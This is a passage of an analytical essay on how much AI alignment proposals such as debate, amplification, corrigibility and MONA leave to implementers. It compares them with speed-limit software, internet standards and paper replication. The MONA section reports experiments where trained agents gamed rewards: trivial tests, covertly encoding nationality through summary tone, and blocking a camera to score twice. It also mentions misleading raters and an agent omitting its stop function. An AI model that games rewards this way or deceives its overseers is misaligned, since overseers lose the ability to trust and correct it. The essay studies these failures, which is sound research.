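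Burns and colleagues had also subtracted the average difference between texts ending in "Yes" and texts ending in "No", so that the probe wouldn't just detect the last word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt to repair the method, points out that this step assumes the most prominent remaining feature will be knowledge. Adding more rules of logic to the loss may not help, because Alice's beliefs can obey them too. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing what a model knows from what a character in the text believes.

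### Acting on approval

Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents went more smoothly. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating rather than pursuing a goal of its own. In *Iterated Amplification*, Christiano lists approval-directed agents among the intuitions behind amplification, and calls these intuitions "considerably more informal" than the scheme itself.

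Several of the researchers who had tested the probes later formalized a similar idea. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, started from a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives an action credit for everything the agent earns afterwards. An agent can therefore learn to set up a trick in one step and profit from it in a later one. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", gives each action credit only for

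immediate reward + overseer's approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still carry out long plans, provided that each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by poor code. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

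In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's, and to base its decision on the tone. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

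The last setting was Camera Dropbox, a gridworld where the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The ordinary agent blocked the camera so it could score twice, but the MONA agent didn't.

The researchers designed these settings to produce cheating. In early versions of the programming task, the model seldom tried to cheat, and both kinds of training gave safe results. An experiment with auctions was inconclusive. The comparison is therefore good evidence that MONA removes this incentive where it exists, but we can't infer from it how often ordinary training would cause the problem elsewhere.

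### What carried over and what they had to choose

MONA keeps the central part of Christiano's idea, in which the overseer rates actions in advance and supplies any foresight. It also keeps the main drawback. Christiano had written that such an agent's decisions are limited by its own ability or Hugh's, whichever is smaller. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top Go players during the game but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems, whose cheating people can still mostly detect and correct.

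Christiano expected one version of his agent to make no effort to influence Hugh's judgments. The analysis in *MONA* is less optimistic about manipulation. It finds that an agent gains nothing by arranging for better ratings later, but can still gain by misleading the rater about the current action. The method also doesn't prevent one-step cheating, such as writing code that hard-codes the expected test outputs. And a model that picked up its own goals elsewhere might pursue a long plan that this training never rewarded.

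Christiano had left open how Hugh should use his rating scale, but gave an example in which the choice changes what the agent does. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing but believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent drives across. If Hugh instead rates the detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge would collapse, the agent takes the detour.

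Farquhar and colleagues also had to decide how long a step is and how many steps ahead the agent may optimize. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon made cheating more likely, but a short one made the agent fail at the task when the approval was noisy. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave the intended behavior.

The most important choice was where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues list six options. These range from an overseer who predicts how he would finish the task himself to one who watches what happens, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. They tested one of the riskier options on the loan task. A frozen model made the loan decision from each summary, and the outcome served as approval for the summary. Cheating came back because the frozen model also responded to the summary's tone.

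Christiano's text doesn't rule this out. It tells Hugh to prefer actions that he expects to have better consequences, and lets him think at length. If Hugh runs a simulation before giving his rating, he seems to follow those instructions, but he would reward cheating that he wouldn't reward if he relied on his own judgment. So even the case that went most smoothly left one important point unspecified. Farquhar and colleagues found the problem themselves and added a rule that the overseer may predict an action's consequences but may not observe them.

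### Why this case was easier

Christiano described a procedure, and each part of it had a counterpart in existing software, whereas programmers have to work out their own definitions of "low impact" and "what the model believes". Ratings could serve as rewards, and "take the highest-rated action" meant shortening the horizon to one step. Developers already trained chatbots on people's ratings of single answers, which is nearly the same thing. *MONA* is also narrower than the 2014 idea, since it covers only cheating that takes several steps. It came eleven years later, when language models were capable enough to cheat in ways worth studying.

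Much of the ease, however, comes from leaving the difficult part to the overseer, whose approval takes the place of a definition of a good action. For Camera Dropbox, the researchers calculated perfect approval from a policy that already behaved as intended. Nobody will have such a policy for a task that people don't know how to do.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA without perfect approval. Using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, Heath first confirmed that the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained on examples of intended behavior and cheating. The best of the resulting agents also never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time.

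Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, as Heath points out, so we can't tell whether imperfect approval would remain safe once the agent became competent. Training longer with the same classifiers would be an easy way to find out.

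## How much do written specifications leave open in other fields?

Alignment proposals leave implementers a lot to decide, but so does nearly any document that people turn into software or equipment. We can't call these proposals unusually vague without knowing how much other texts leave open. Nobody has measured this on a single scale, but some researchers have given the same law or technical standard to many programmers and compared the results, and others have recorded what people needed besides the published text to replicate an experiment.

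### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers, working separately, to automate enforcing speed limits. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were computer science students at the US military academy at West Point and had two weeks. They all used the same list of speed limits and the same speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius. Each program had to detect when the driver broke the law and issue mock tickets.

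*Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) reports that a group of programmers told to implement the letter of a speeding law issued 498 tickets for a 66-minute drive, while a group told to implement its intent issued one. The driver rarely exceeded the limit, and never by more than 10 miles per hour. According to the Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the full set of programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

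The programmers had to decide what counts as one offense. Suppose a sensor records the car's speed once a second and the driver goes three miles per hour over the limit for a minute. A program issues 60 tickets if it treats each reading as an offense, one if it treats the whole minute as a single offense, and none if it tolerates an extra five miles per hour. Tolerance matters even for careful drivers, because the Prius went over the limit on hills with its cruise control set exactly at the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes these choices as "unanticipated degrees of freedom".

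Shay and colleagues told the two groups to read the law differently, so the gap between 498 tickets and one partly reflects those instructions, not just ambiguity in the law. In this respect, the study resembles the experiment in which AI judges applied different methods of interpretation to the same principles. The variation among programs within each group would be a better measure of ambiguity, but Beyer gives only one figure per group.

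Some programmers also received a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. Their results would help show whether a longer text solves the problem, but neither Beyer nor Ars Technica reports how many tickets their programs issued. Shay and colleagues evidently thought more detail would help. Ars Technica quotes them as writing that results can vary widely unless the authorities take precautions such as drafting a software specification and testing the programs rigorously.

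Speed limits cause less trouble when police officers enforce them than when software does. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that lawmakers probably assumed enforcement would take time and effort. The commuter's route had at most two police cars on any given day, and often none, whereas a program could issue over 500 tickets for a single trip. An officer also decides how far over the limit drivers can go, and can make an exception for someone rushing a passenger to the hospital. Programmers have to make such decisions in advance, and they won't think of everything. In one of the article's examples, a robotic car slides through a stop sign on snow and records that it stopped, because its wheels had stopped turning.

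A speed limit is therefore complete enough for the people who normally enforce it, but not for a programmer. When Shay and colleagues asked the students whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, nearly all said no, and one said yes only if she could add a secret exception for herself. The early alignment proposals were likewise written for other researchers, who could be expected to notice problems and ask questions. A builder who follows such a proposal literally may also end up with something nobody wanted.

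A speed limit counts as underdetermined under the test used for alignment proposals, because equally defensible programs that implement it can disagree about whether a driver broke the law at all. Alignment proposals are therefore not unusual in failing the test, since even a text that amounts to one number fails it. The experiment cannot show whether alignment proposals leave more open than a speed limit does, because there is no way to convert a difference in tickets into a difference in how often a debate judge is right.

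### Bringing in lawyers

One response is that the programmers in such projects know too little law, and another is that people pick the wrong laws to automate. Some scholars expect tax law, with its formulas, to be much easier to program than criminal law, which involves judgments about blame. But when Shay's team presented its experiment, law professor Harry Surden pointed out that tax software also contains many judgments, which the US tax authorities accept more or less without question.

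Nel Escher, Ben Green and colleagues tested whether legal expertise helps by observing fifteen teams turn a bankruptcy statute into software. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six also included legal experts. Even the mixed teams mostly built tools that gave incorrect legal advice and applied standards that were too harsh, and the participants did not notice the errors. In a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), the researchers blame an "epistemic divide" between computer science and law.

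In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) had legally trained people translate parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code. The participants' versions became significantly more alike after manual and automated checks, which focused on whether the code followed the programming language's rules and conventions. Some of the original variation therefore came from how people wrote code rather than how they read the Act. Versions that become more alike after such checks can still share the same legal mistake.

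These studies measured errors and similarity, which don't show how much a statute leaves open, because a team can misread a clear sentence. The studies do suggest that alignment researchers are not unusual in failing to notice when a translation has gone wrong. Harms's formula for corrigibility rewarded disasters, and as far as he could tell, no reader had noticed.

### Standards that have to work together

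Internet engineers have a more direct way to find gaps in a text. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes its standards as Requests for Comments (RFCs), written mostly in English. A document can reach the highest level, Internet Standard, only if at least two independent implementations of it work with each other. Under an older version of this rule, the authors had to remove any feature that two such implementations had not demonstrated. If two companies read a sentence differently, their products may fail to communicate, and someone will look for the cause.

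Yen, Lévai and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-Automated Protocol Disambiguation and Code Generation*, examined a simple 1981 standard for ICMP, which computers use to send each other error reports and test messages. The tool ping, for example, sends an ICMP message to another machine and waits for the reply. Yen and colleagues looked at code that 39 students in a graduate networking course had already written from the standard and related documents. Linux could correctly read the replies from 24 of the 39 programs. Of the other 15, one did not compile and 14 had errors.

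One sentence in the standard specifies how to calculate the checksum, a number that lets the recipient detect whether a message was damaged in transit. It specifies where the calculation starts but not where it stops. The students came up with seven interpretations. Some covered only part of the ICMP header, some included the message's contents, and some used a fixed number such as 8 or 36.

But ambiguity was not the only cause of the failures. Only about five of the 14 faulty programs had an incorrect checksum or produced replies that Linux discarded. Eight had errors in a different header, and four put bytes in the wrong order, which is a common programming error. Yen and colleagues caution that experienced developers might not make the same mistakes.

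Yen and colleagues then built a program called SAGE to look for gaps in the text. It converts each sentence into logical statements and uses knowledge of how engineers write to discard implausible readings. If more than one reading remains, a person has to rewrite the sentence. SAGE then generates code and tests it, which can reveal behavior that the standard doesn't specify. In the ICMP document, it found five ambiguous sentences, three of them distinct, and six underspecified variants of a single sentence. Their 2020 preprint includes an instruction to change the "type code", although the message has separate "type" and "code" fields.

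After the researchers rewrote the sentences that SAGE had flagged, SAGE produced code that worked perfectly with ping and with traceroute, another standard tool. Careful editing could therefore fill the few gaps that mattered in the ICMP document. It could also fill some gaps in alignment proposals, such as the missing rule that debaters must answer questions, but nobody has found wording that fixes the problem of obfuscated arguments.

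The IETF's requirement doesn't catch everything. Developers often write a reference implementation, an example for others to follow, while drafting a standard, but Yen and colleagues point out that they may not notice subtle ambiguities in the text. Companies that write their own code years later, often to avoid intellectual property problems, may get subtly incompatible results. The industry therefore also holds events where companies test their products against each other. Formal specifications could remove much of the ambiguity, but engineers have found them too cumbersome. *RFC2TLA+* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to extract formal models from RFCs, so that engineers can look for defects without writing the models by hand.

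Alignment proposals look worse than internet standards in this comparison, partly because Yen and colleagues chose ICMP for its simplicity. The bigger difference is that internet implementations have to work together, which helps people find mistakes. Two laboratories that build debate systems never have to connect them, so they may never discover that they read the 2018 paper differently. For example, the Gemini and Qwen experiments on trained critics gave conflicting results, and nobody has identified the cause.

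Compatibility is also a much easier goal than safety. Two ICMP programs are compatible if they exchange messages correctly, whether or not the protocol is good. If two corrigible agents were built from the same list of requirements, they could behave identically and both leave out the stop function on a construction machine.

### What authors had to add to their papers

Machine learning papers are a closer comparison, because many alignment proposals appear in them. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce 20 recent papers from a leading conference. The agents must write all the code themselves, without looking at the original code.

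The researchers first screened out papers that lacked enough detail to reproduce the results. Even so, they prepared an addendum for each remaining paper with clarifications from its authors. They also spent several weeks per paper developing a grading scheme with one of its authors. The 20 schemes contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria. For example, one requires the program to rescale rewards to between 0 and 1, multiply them by 32 and round down.

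Starace and colleagues considered the addenda necessary even for papers that had already passed a check for completeness, which suggests that gaps are normal even in well-regarded work. The papers' original code would not have filled all of these gaps, because it was often incomplete or buggy. However, an addendum doesn't prove that a paper had a serious gap, since some of the notes only explain which parts of the paper an agent may ignore. Starace and colleagues also don't report how much worse people or agents did without the clarifications.

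The definition of success was also open. Starace and colleagues write that many other grading schemes for the same papers would have been just as valid. Someone had to decide which results were important and how much each should count, and two fair graders could give the same attempt different scores.

People with doctoral training in machine learning also tried to reproduce a few of the papers, using the addenda. On three papers, the best of three attempts scored an average of 41.4% after 48 hours of work. This score is a poor guide to how much the papers left out, because reproducing even a perfectly described experiment can take more than 48 hours.

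Papers that report a trained system seem to leave similar kinds of gaps whether or not they concern alignment. Bai and colleagues described constitutional training in detail, yet Zhang still had to make choices when repeating it on a small model. Most of the older proposals are not comparable, because *PaperBench* excluded purely theoretical papers, papers that needed people to supply data and papers that depended on closed models. These rules would exclude the 2015 work on corrigibility, the physics debates and much of the research on language-model debate. The screening made *PaperBench* practical, but it removed the kind of text this comparison most needs.

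### AI agents as implementers

Researchers could also use AI agents to measure how much a text leaves open. *LLMs Unleashed* describes a system that uses language models to write code for ICMP and three other internet protocols directly from the RFCs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing many versions of a program from one specification. Engineers first proposed writing multiple versions in 1978 to make software more reliable, because they expected independent versions to contain different mistakes, but this was usually too expensive outside safety-critical systems.

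Alignment researchers could repeat the speed-limit experiment with their own texts. They could give 50 agents the 2018 debate paper, have each build the system it describes, and compare the systems' answers to the same questions. They could then give another 50 agents a longer version of the paper and see whether their systems were more alike. Giving agents an ordinary machine learning paper of similar length as well would provide the direct comparison with alignment papers that is now missing.

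Using only agents based on the same model might understate the problem, because they may all resolve an ambiguity the same way. Interpretations of the principle about equality, for instance, varied much more across five models than across different methods of interpretation used with one model. Researchers would therefore want agents from several companies, and preferably some human programmers too.

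### Lasers that nobody could build from papers

Written information is not always enough for a stranger to do the work, although all these comparisons assume that a better text would be. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser from Canada. Nobody succeeded using only written sources. Every successful builder had been in contact with people who had a working laser. Advice from an intermediary who hadn't built one was not enough, and even direct contact did not guarantee success.

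Collins attributed this to tacit knowledge, things people know how to do but don't write down, sometimes because they are unaware of them. For instance, early builders kept one electrical lead short without realizing that its length mattered. They could not have included this in a paper, but a visitor who copied their layout would have kept the lead short too.

Contact with the inventors is common in alignment research too. Christiano and Irving helped test debate with physics puzzles, and Christiano helped run the book-summary experiment. Careful readers who had only his posts often misunderstood him. Experiments by the inventors and their colleagues therefore can't show whether the written proposal would have been enough for anyone else.

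Outsiders have worked from the published text in a few cases. Holtman started from the 2015 list of requirements for corrigibility, and Zhang from the paper on constitutional training. Zhang's model ended up repeating itself, but we can't tell whether this was because the paper left out practical knowledge or because the model was too small.

The laser builders at least knew when they had failed, because a working laser of this type could vaporize concrete. An alignment team has no such test, so if it misunderstands a proposal, its system may still run, score well and appear safe.

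## Does a failed prototype count against the proposal?

When an alignment prototype fails, it can be hard to tell whether the proposal is wrong, because the team tested it together with everything they added to make it run, such as models, prompts, judges and time limits. Anyone who likes the proposal can blame one of these additions. Similarly, when a newly built laser doesn't work, the published design may be wrong, or the builder may have made one electrical lead too long.

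The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in 1906. He argued that physicists can't test a hypothesis on its own, because predicting what they will observe also requires assumptions about their instruments and surroundings. When the prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

When a prototype fails, it is sometimes right to blame the additions rather than the proposal. In the 19th century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, so they looked for another planet, which they named Vulcan, but there was none. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's replacement accounted for Mercury's orbit in 1915.

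Research on debate has had a case like Uranus. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debate in two experiments in 2022. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues, found a benefit using questions from the same collection. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Michael and colleagues attribute the difference to longer debates, which continued until the judge chose to stop, and to the gap in ability between debaters and judge. Giving up on debate in 2022 would have been premature. But the explanation came after the results, and the newer experiment changed both factors at once, so it can't show how much each mattered.

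### People and weak models as stand-ins

Most prototypes also use stand-ins for AI systems that don't exist yet, and a stand-in can make a scheme look better or worse than it is. Irving and Askell describe both problems in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. In one game, two people argued about whether a picture showed a cat, and the judge could check only a pixel or two. The honest player usually won, but Irving and Askell couldn't tell whether the same would happen with AI. The judge could, for example, give each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. People find it hard to invent details that quickly, but an AI might not.

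Irving and Askell worried most about this kind of false success. They thought a negative result might be easier to believe, because they expected alignment to get harder as AI becomes more capable. But in one of their own informal debates, about theoretical computer science, the liar won because the judge misunderstood the question and the honest debater didn't realize what the judge was thinking. In the next debate, on a different question, a judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest debater.

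Language models bring other problems. Carro and colleagues needed two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to defend opposite claims, but its developers had trained it to be truthful. The copies might have settled on the same position in different words, so the researchers required each to follow one general line of argument throughout. A debater trained to win by any means probably wouldn't need this rule.

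Their judges differed too. Debate made human judges more accurate and the small model Gemma-3-4B much less accurate. Carro and colleagues place both among the judges furthest below the debaters in ability, so a large gap can't by itself explain why debate failed with Gemma. A team that tested only Gemma would have seen debate clearly fail, but could have concluded very little about debate with human judges.

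### The theory-practice gap

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on amplification, distinguishes two reasons why an aligned AI might be less capable than one trained without regard for alignment. One is that known alignment methods have limits even in theory. The other is that developers won't carry them out perfectly, for instance because good human feedback is hard to collect. He uses the term "theory-practice gap" for the difference between what a method could achieve in theory and what developers would achieve with it.

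A failed prototype is often evidence only of this gap. Shlegeris thinks known methods would fall short even without the gap, because they tend to restrict an AI to reasoning that people can follow, and people may be unable to grasp some useful concepts. If so, developers could implement amplification perfectly and still build a much weaker system than a competitor who ignored alignment.

Researchers who disagree about the theoretical limits also disagree about the value of prototypes. In Shlegeris's deliberately stereotyped account, people with a machine learning background expect models to generalize well, so they think most of the remaining work is practical. A working prototype would not change the minds of people closer to MIRI much, because they think proposals fall so far short in theory that even perfect implementation would hardly help.

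The distinction is also hard to apply. If a method requires solving a problem that takes too much computation, such as factoring RSA-2048, Shlegeris considers that a practical difficulty. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, would count it against the theory. Obfuscated arguments, whose errors neither debater can locate, are a problem of this kind, so the two researchers could classify the same failed debate differently. Shah's classification seems more useful here, because better raters or a larger budget would not help anyone find the error.

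### Proposals as research programs

Some researchers don't treat proposals as specifications. adamShimi's *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021) distinguishes work that clarifies problems from work that tests ideas experimentally. In the comments, adamShimi describes mathematical models as tools for clarifying an intuition, and says the intuition is what researchers really care about.

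Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that MIRI's early mathematical work was meant to clear up confusions, never to write down a perfectly aligned AI from scratch. Its researchers had tried to sketch how to align an AI, immediately run into puzzles about self-reference and hypothetical events, and tried to resolve these so they could return to the sketch. He compared this to chess, saying that someone confused about whether a computer could play chess even in principle would struggle to design a good chess program.

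On this view, a proposal resembles what the philosopher Imre Lakatos called a research program. Its supporters keep a core idea and change the surrounding assumptions when something fails. Lakatos did not think one failure should end a program. He judged a program by whether the changes led to new predictions that turned out to be right or only explained away the latest failure.

Debate has done fairly well by this standard so far. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the prover-estimator rules in response to obfuscated arguments, but the rules also imply that an honest debater should be able to win with a stable argument and may lose with a fragile one. That prediction is new, and experimenters could test it. Changing a word limit after a bad result may be a sensible repair, but it doesn't lead to a prediction of this kind.

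The defense is weaker when someone wants to rely on a proposal. A company can't base an AI's safety on a research program, because it needs a specific version that works. adamShimi accepts that clarifying problems is not enough, since researchers would then know what to do in the abstract but have no way to do it in time.

### What early experiments can test

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, wants researchers to build more, because engineers in other fields make much of their progress by improving prototypes. She hopes they will then encounter serious problems while models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. In one method she suggests, called "sandwiching", researchers could take a model that knows more medicine than most people but less than doctors, then look for ways to help laypeople supervise it as well as doctors would. The doctors take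 no part in the training, so researchers can use their judgments as an independent check.

This check matters because, as a commenter on Cotra's essay argued, the most likely failure is an answer that looks good to the people rating it but isn't. If the same people graded the prototype, a failure of this kind would look like success.

Cotra didn't want to present such projects as tests of a single proposal like Christiano's, partly because the theory was still unsettled. This avoids premature verdicts, but it also means that a failure would not count against any particular proposal.

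Ought, by contrast, did set out to test factored cognition. According to Shah, it tried things whose success would support a case for safety, rather than things whose failure would imply that factored cognition doesn't work. Its tasks were therefore very hard. Suppose a group would succeed at such a task 10% of the time if factored cognition works and 1% of the time if it doesn't. For someone undecided, a success raises the probability that factored cognition works from 50% to 91%, while a failure lowers it only to 48%.

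With an easy task, by contrast, failure is more informative than success. If groups would succeed 95% of the time when factored cognition works and 50% of the time when it doesn't, a success raises the probability that it works only to 66%, but a failure lowers it to 9%. Researchers who want to test whether an idea is wrong should therefore choose tasks that would be easy if it were right.

Shah had another reason not to read much into Ought's failures. Amplification is meant to approximate a tree of perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ people, or about 10³⁰. If every person consults two others, 99 rounds of amplification and perfect distillation would be enough. The large tree that Ought had to abandon used 22 people. Shah doesn't expect reasoning on the full scale to look anything like what one person does, and he agreed that amplification might work even if nobody could demonstrate it with people on the hardest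 exercises in a textbook. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it should be able to name an easier test that amplification should pass.

### One name for different things

Readers can also blame a proposal for the failure of something else with the same name. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a contest before a judge. Since 2023, researchers have also used the word for a method in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then usually vote. Elasky and colleagues explicitly distinguish this method from their own. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, likewise distinguishes debate for oversight, which helps a judge assess answers, from debate for producing better answers.

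The distinction is easy to lose track of. Qian cites the 2024 oversight experiments by Kenton and colleagues, along with three studies of the other method, as evidence that debate doesn't consistently beat simpler alternatives, and draws the distinction only afterward.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested whether five copies of a small model did better by voting immediately or by discussing the question first. Averaged over seven tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.9% with an immediate vote and at most 73.8% after discussion. Llama3.1-8B scored 72.4% and at most 69.9%. The experiment had no judge and no model was trying to win, but someone who heard only that "debate" does no better than voting might still count the result against the 2018 proposal.

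There may not have been much of a debate in Qian's experiments. Models discussed opinion questions under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. They reported strong agreement in at least 71% of replies under friendly instructions and at most 19% under hostile ones. Yet in every group of models, a model's final answer matched its original answer at least 92% of the time.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) make a similar complaint about the word "alignment" in *The Empty Signifier Problem*. They compare it to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term with no fixed meaning that different groups fill with their own. Nearly everyone can support "alignment with human values" until researchers collecting data have to choose which behaviors count and who defines them. Some researchers ask raters how well a text is aligned with human values and let them interpret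 the phrase, while others give raters a video and detailed instructions.

They must also decide whether disagreement among raters is an error or something worth recording. Kirk and colleagues found an early study that described human evaluation as subjective and, on the same page, treated disagreement as noise.

The position paper *"AI Alignment" Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* argues that improving alignment in one sense can worsen it in another. For example, an assistant that refuses more requests may be better aligned if the aim is to avoid harm, but worse aligned if the aim is to do what users want. The paper recommends distinguishing the ideal of alignment from the "alignment proxies" that experimenters measure. A failure on one of these proxies counts against a proposal only if its proponents claimed it would improve that proxy. The problem is smaller for narrower terms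 like "corrigibility", since experimenters can at least check whether an agent shut down.

### Which attempts people report

Readers who want to judge a proposal by its record also need to know about failed attempts. Alignment researchers don't have to announce an experiment before they run it, as medical researchers often do. Suppose ten teams independently try a useless method, and each has a 10% chance of a good result by luck. There is a 65% chance that at least one team gets such a result, and if only successful teams publish, the method will look promising.

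We don't know how often this happens in alignment research, but reporting seems uneven. The organizers of Ought's relay programming experiment later explained that they hadn't prioritized writing it up because it was exploratory, though they did eventually publish it. Harms went further and publicly warned people not to use his own corrigibility formula.

The type of research also affects where results appear. adamShimi wrote in 2021 that machine learning conferences almost never published conceptual alignment research, and quoted a comment by Ryan Carey that papers like "AI safety via debate" were very hard to publish there. Someone who read only conference papers would have missed many of the arguments about why schemes fail.

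Even published results can sound better than they are. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, where people's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their significance test gave p = 1.0, so the data provide no real evidence of a gain.

Researchers also drop approaches that haven't failed. Bensinger said that MIRI had diversified mainly because it thought advanced AI might arrive before it could finish its mathematical work. MIRI still considered further progress on that work useful, so counting it as a failed approach would be a mistake.

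### When a failure counts against the idea

One reasonable rule is to count a failure against a proposal if the failure recurs in several faithful variants of the prototype, or if a proof explains it. Both conditions take some care to apply.

For repeated failures to count against a proposal, the prototypes have to differ in whatever its supporters might blame. Parrish and colleagues tested debates with one turn and with two, and neither helped, but both were short, so supporters could still blame the length. Similarly, if ten versions of debate all fail with Gemma as the stand-in judge, the problem may be Gemma rather than debate.

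Choi and colleagues varied much more, trying three patterns of communication and three lengths of discussion. With both models, all nine combinations scored lower on average than an immediate vote. However, Qwen's result depended heavily on a simple arithmetic test, where it scored 99% with a vote and at most 84% after discussion. Without that test, Qwen averages 73.4% with its best version of discussion and 73.2% with a vote.

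They also proved that, under certain assumptions, discussion doesn't make models more accurate on average. In their theory, each model gives every possible answer a weight and chooses an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. It then adds one to an answer's weight for each model that gave that answer. Suppose five models each give the right answer a weight of 6 and a wrong answer a weight of 4, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five will answer correctly, which raises the weights to 9 and 6 and leaves each model's chance of being right at 60%. Voting does help, since a majority of the five is right about 68% of the time even before any discussion.

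The proof assumes that models count answers and ignore how good the arguments are. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) changes this by giving more weight to confident answers. If right answers tend to come with more confidence, accuracy rises on average. If three right answers in the example count 1.2 each and two wrong ones count 1 each, the right answer's share becomes 9.6/15.6, or about 62%.

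*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes another theory by Hu and colleagues, in which discussion can beat voting if at least one answer is strongly consistent with the truth. The two theories are compatible because they make different assumptions about how models respond to each other. A proof therefore counts against every version of a proposal that meets its assumptions, including ones nobody has built, but not against other versions.

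| Failure | Did it survive relevant variants? | Is there a proof or calculation? | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short debates did not help readers (Parrish and colleagues) | No, a later experiment with longer debates found a gain | No | Those short debates |
| Ought's relay experiment | Not tested | No | Very little |
| Discussion did not beat voting (Choi and colleagues) | Mostly | Yes, if models only count answers | Discussion in which models ignore the quality of arguments |
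| An indifferent agent left out its stop function | Yes, until Holtman added a penalty | Yes | Utility indifference on its own |
| Harms's formula rewarded disasters | Not for the original formula | Yes | The formula, but not the verbal idea |
| Obfuscated arguments | Yes, although newer rules handle stable arguments | Partly | Debate about arguments that are too long to check and too fragile for the newer rules |

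Supporters can still avoid the rule by saying that none of the failed variants was faithful to the proposal, which is easy to do when the proposal is vague. Supporters and experimenters could prevent this by agreeing beforehand which versions count as faithful and which result would change the supporters' minds.
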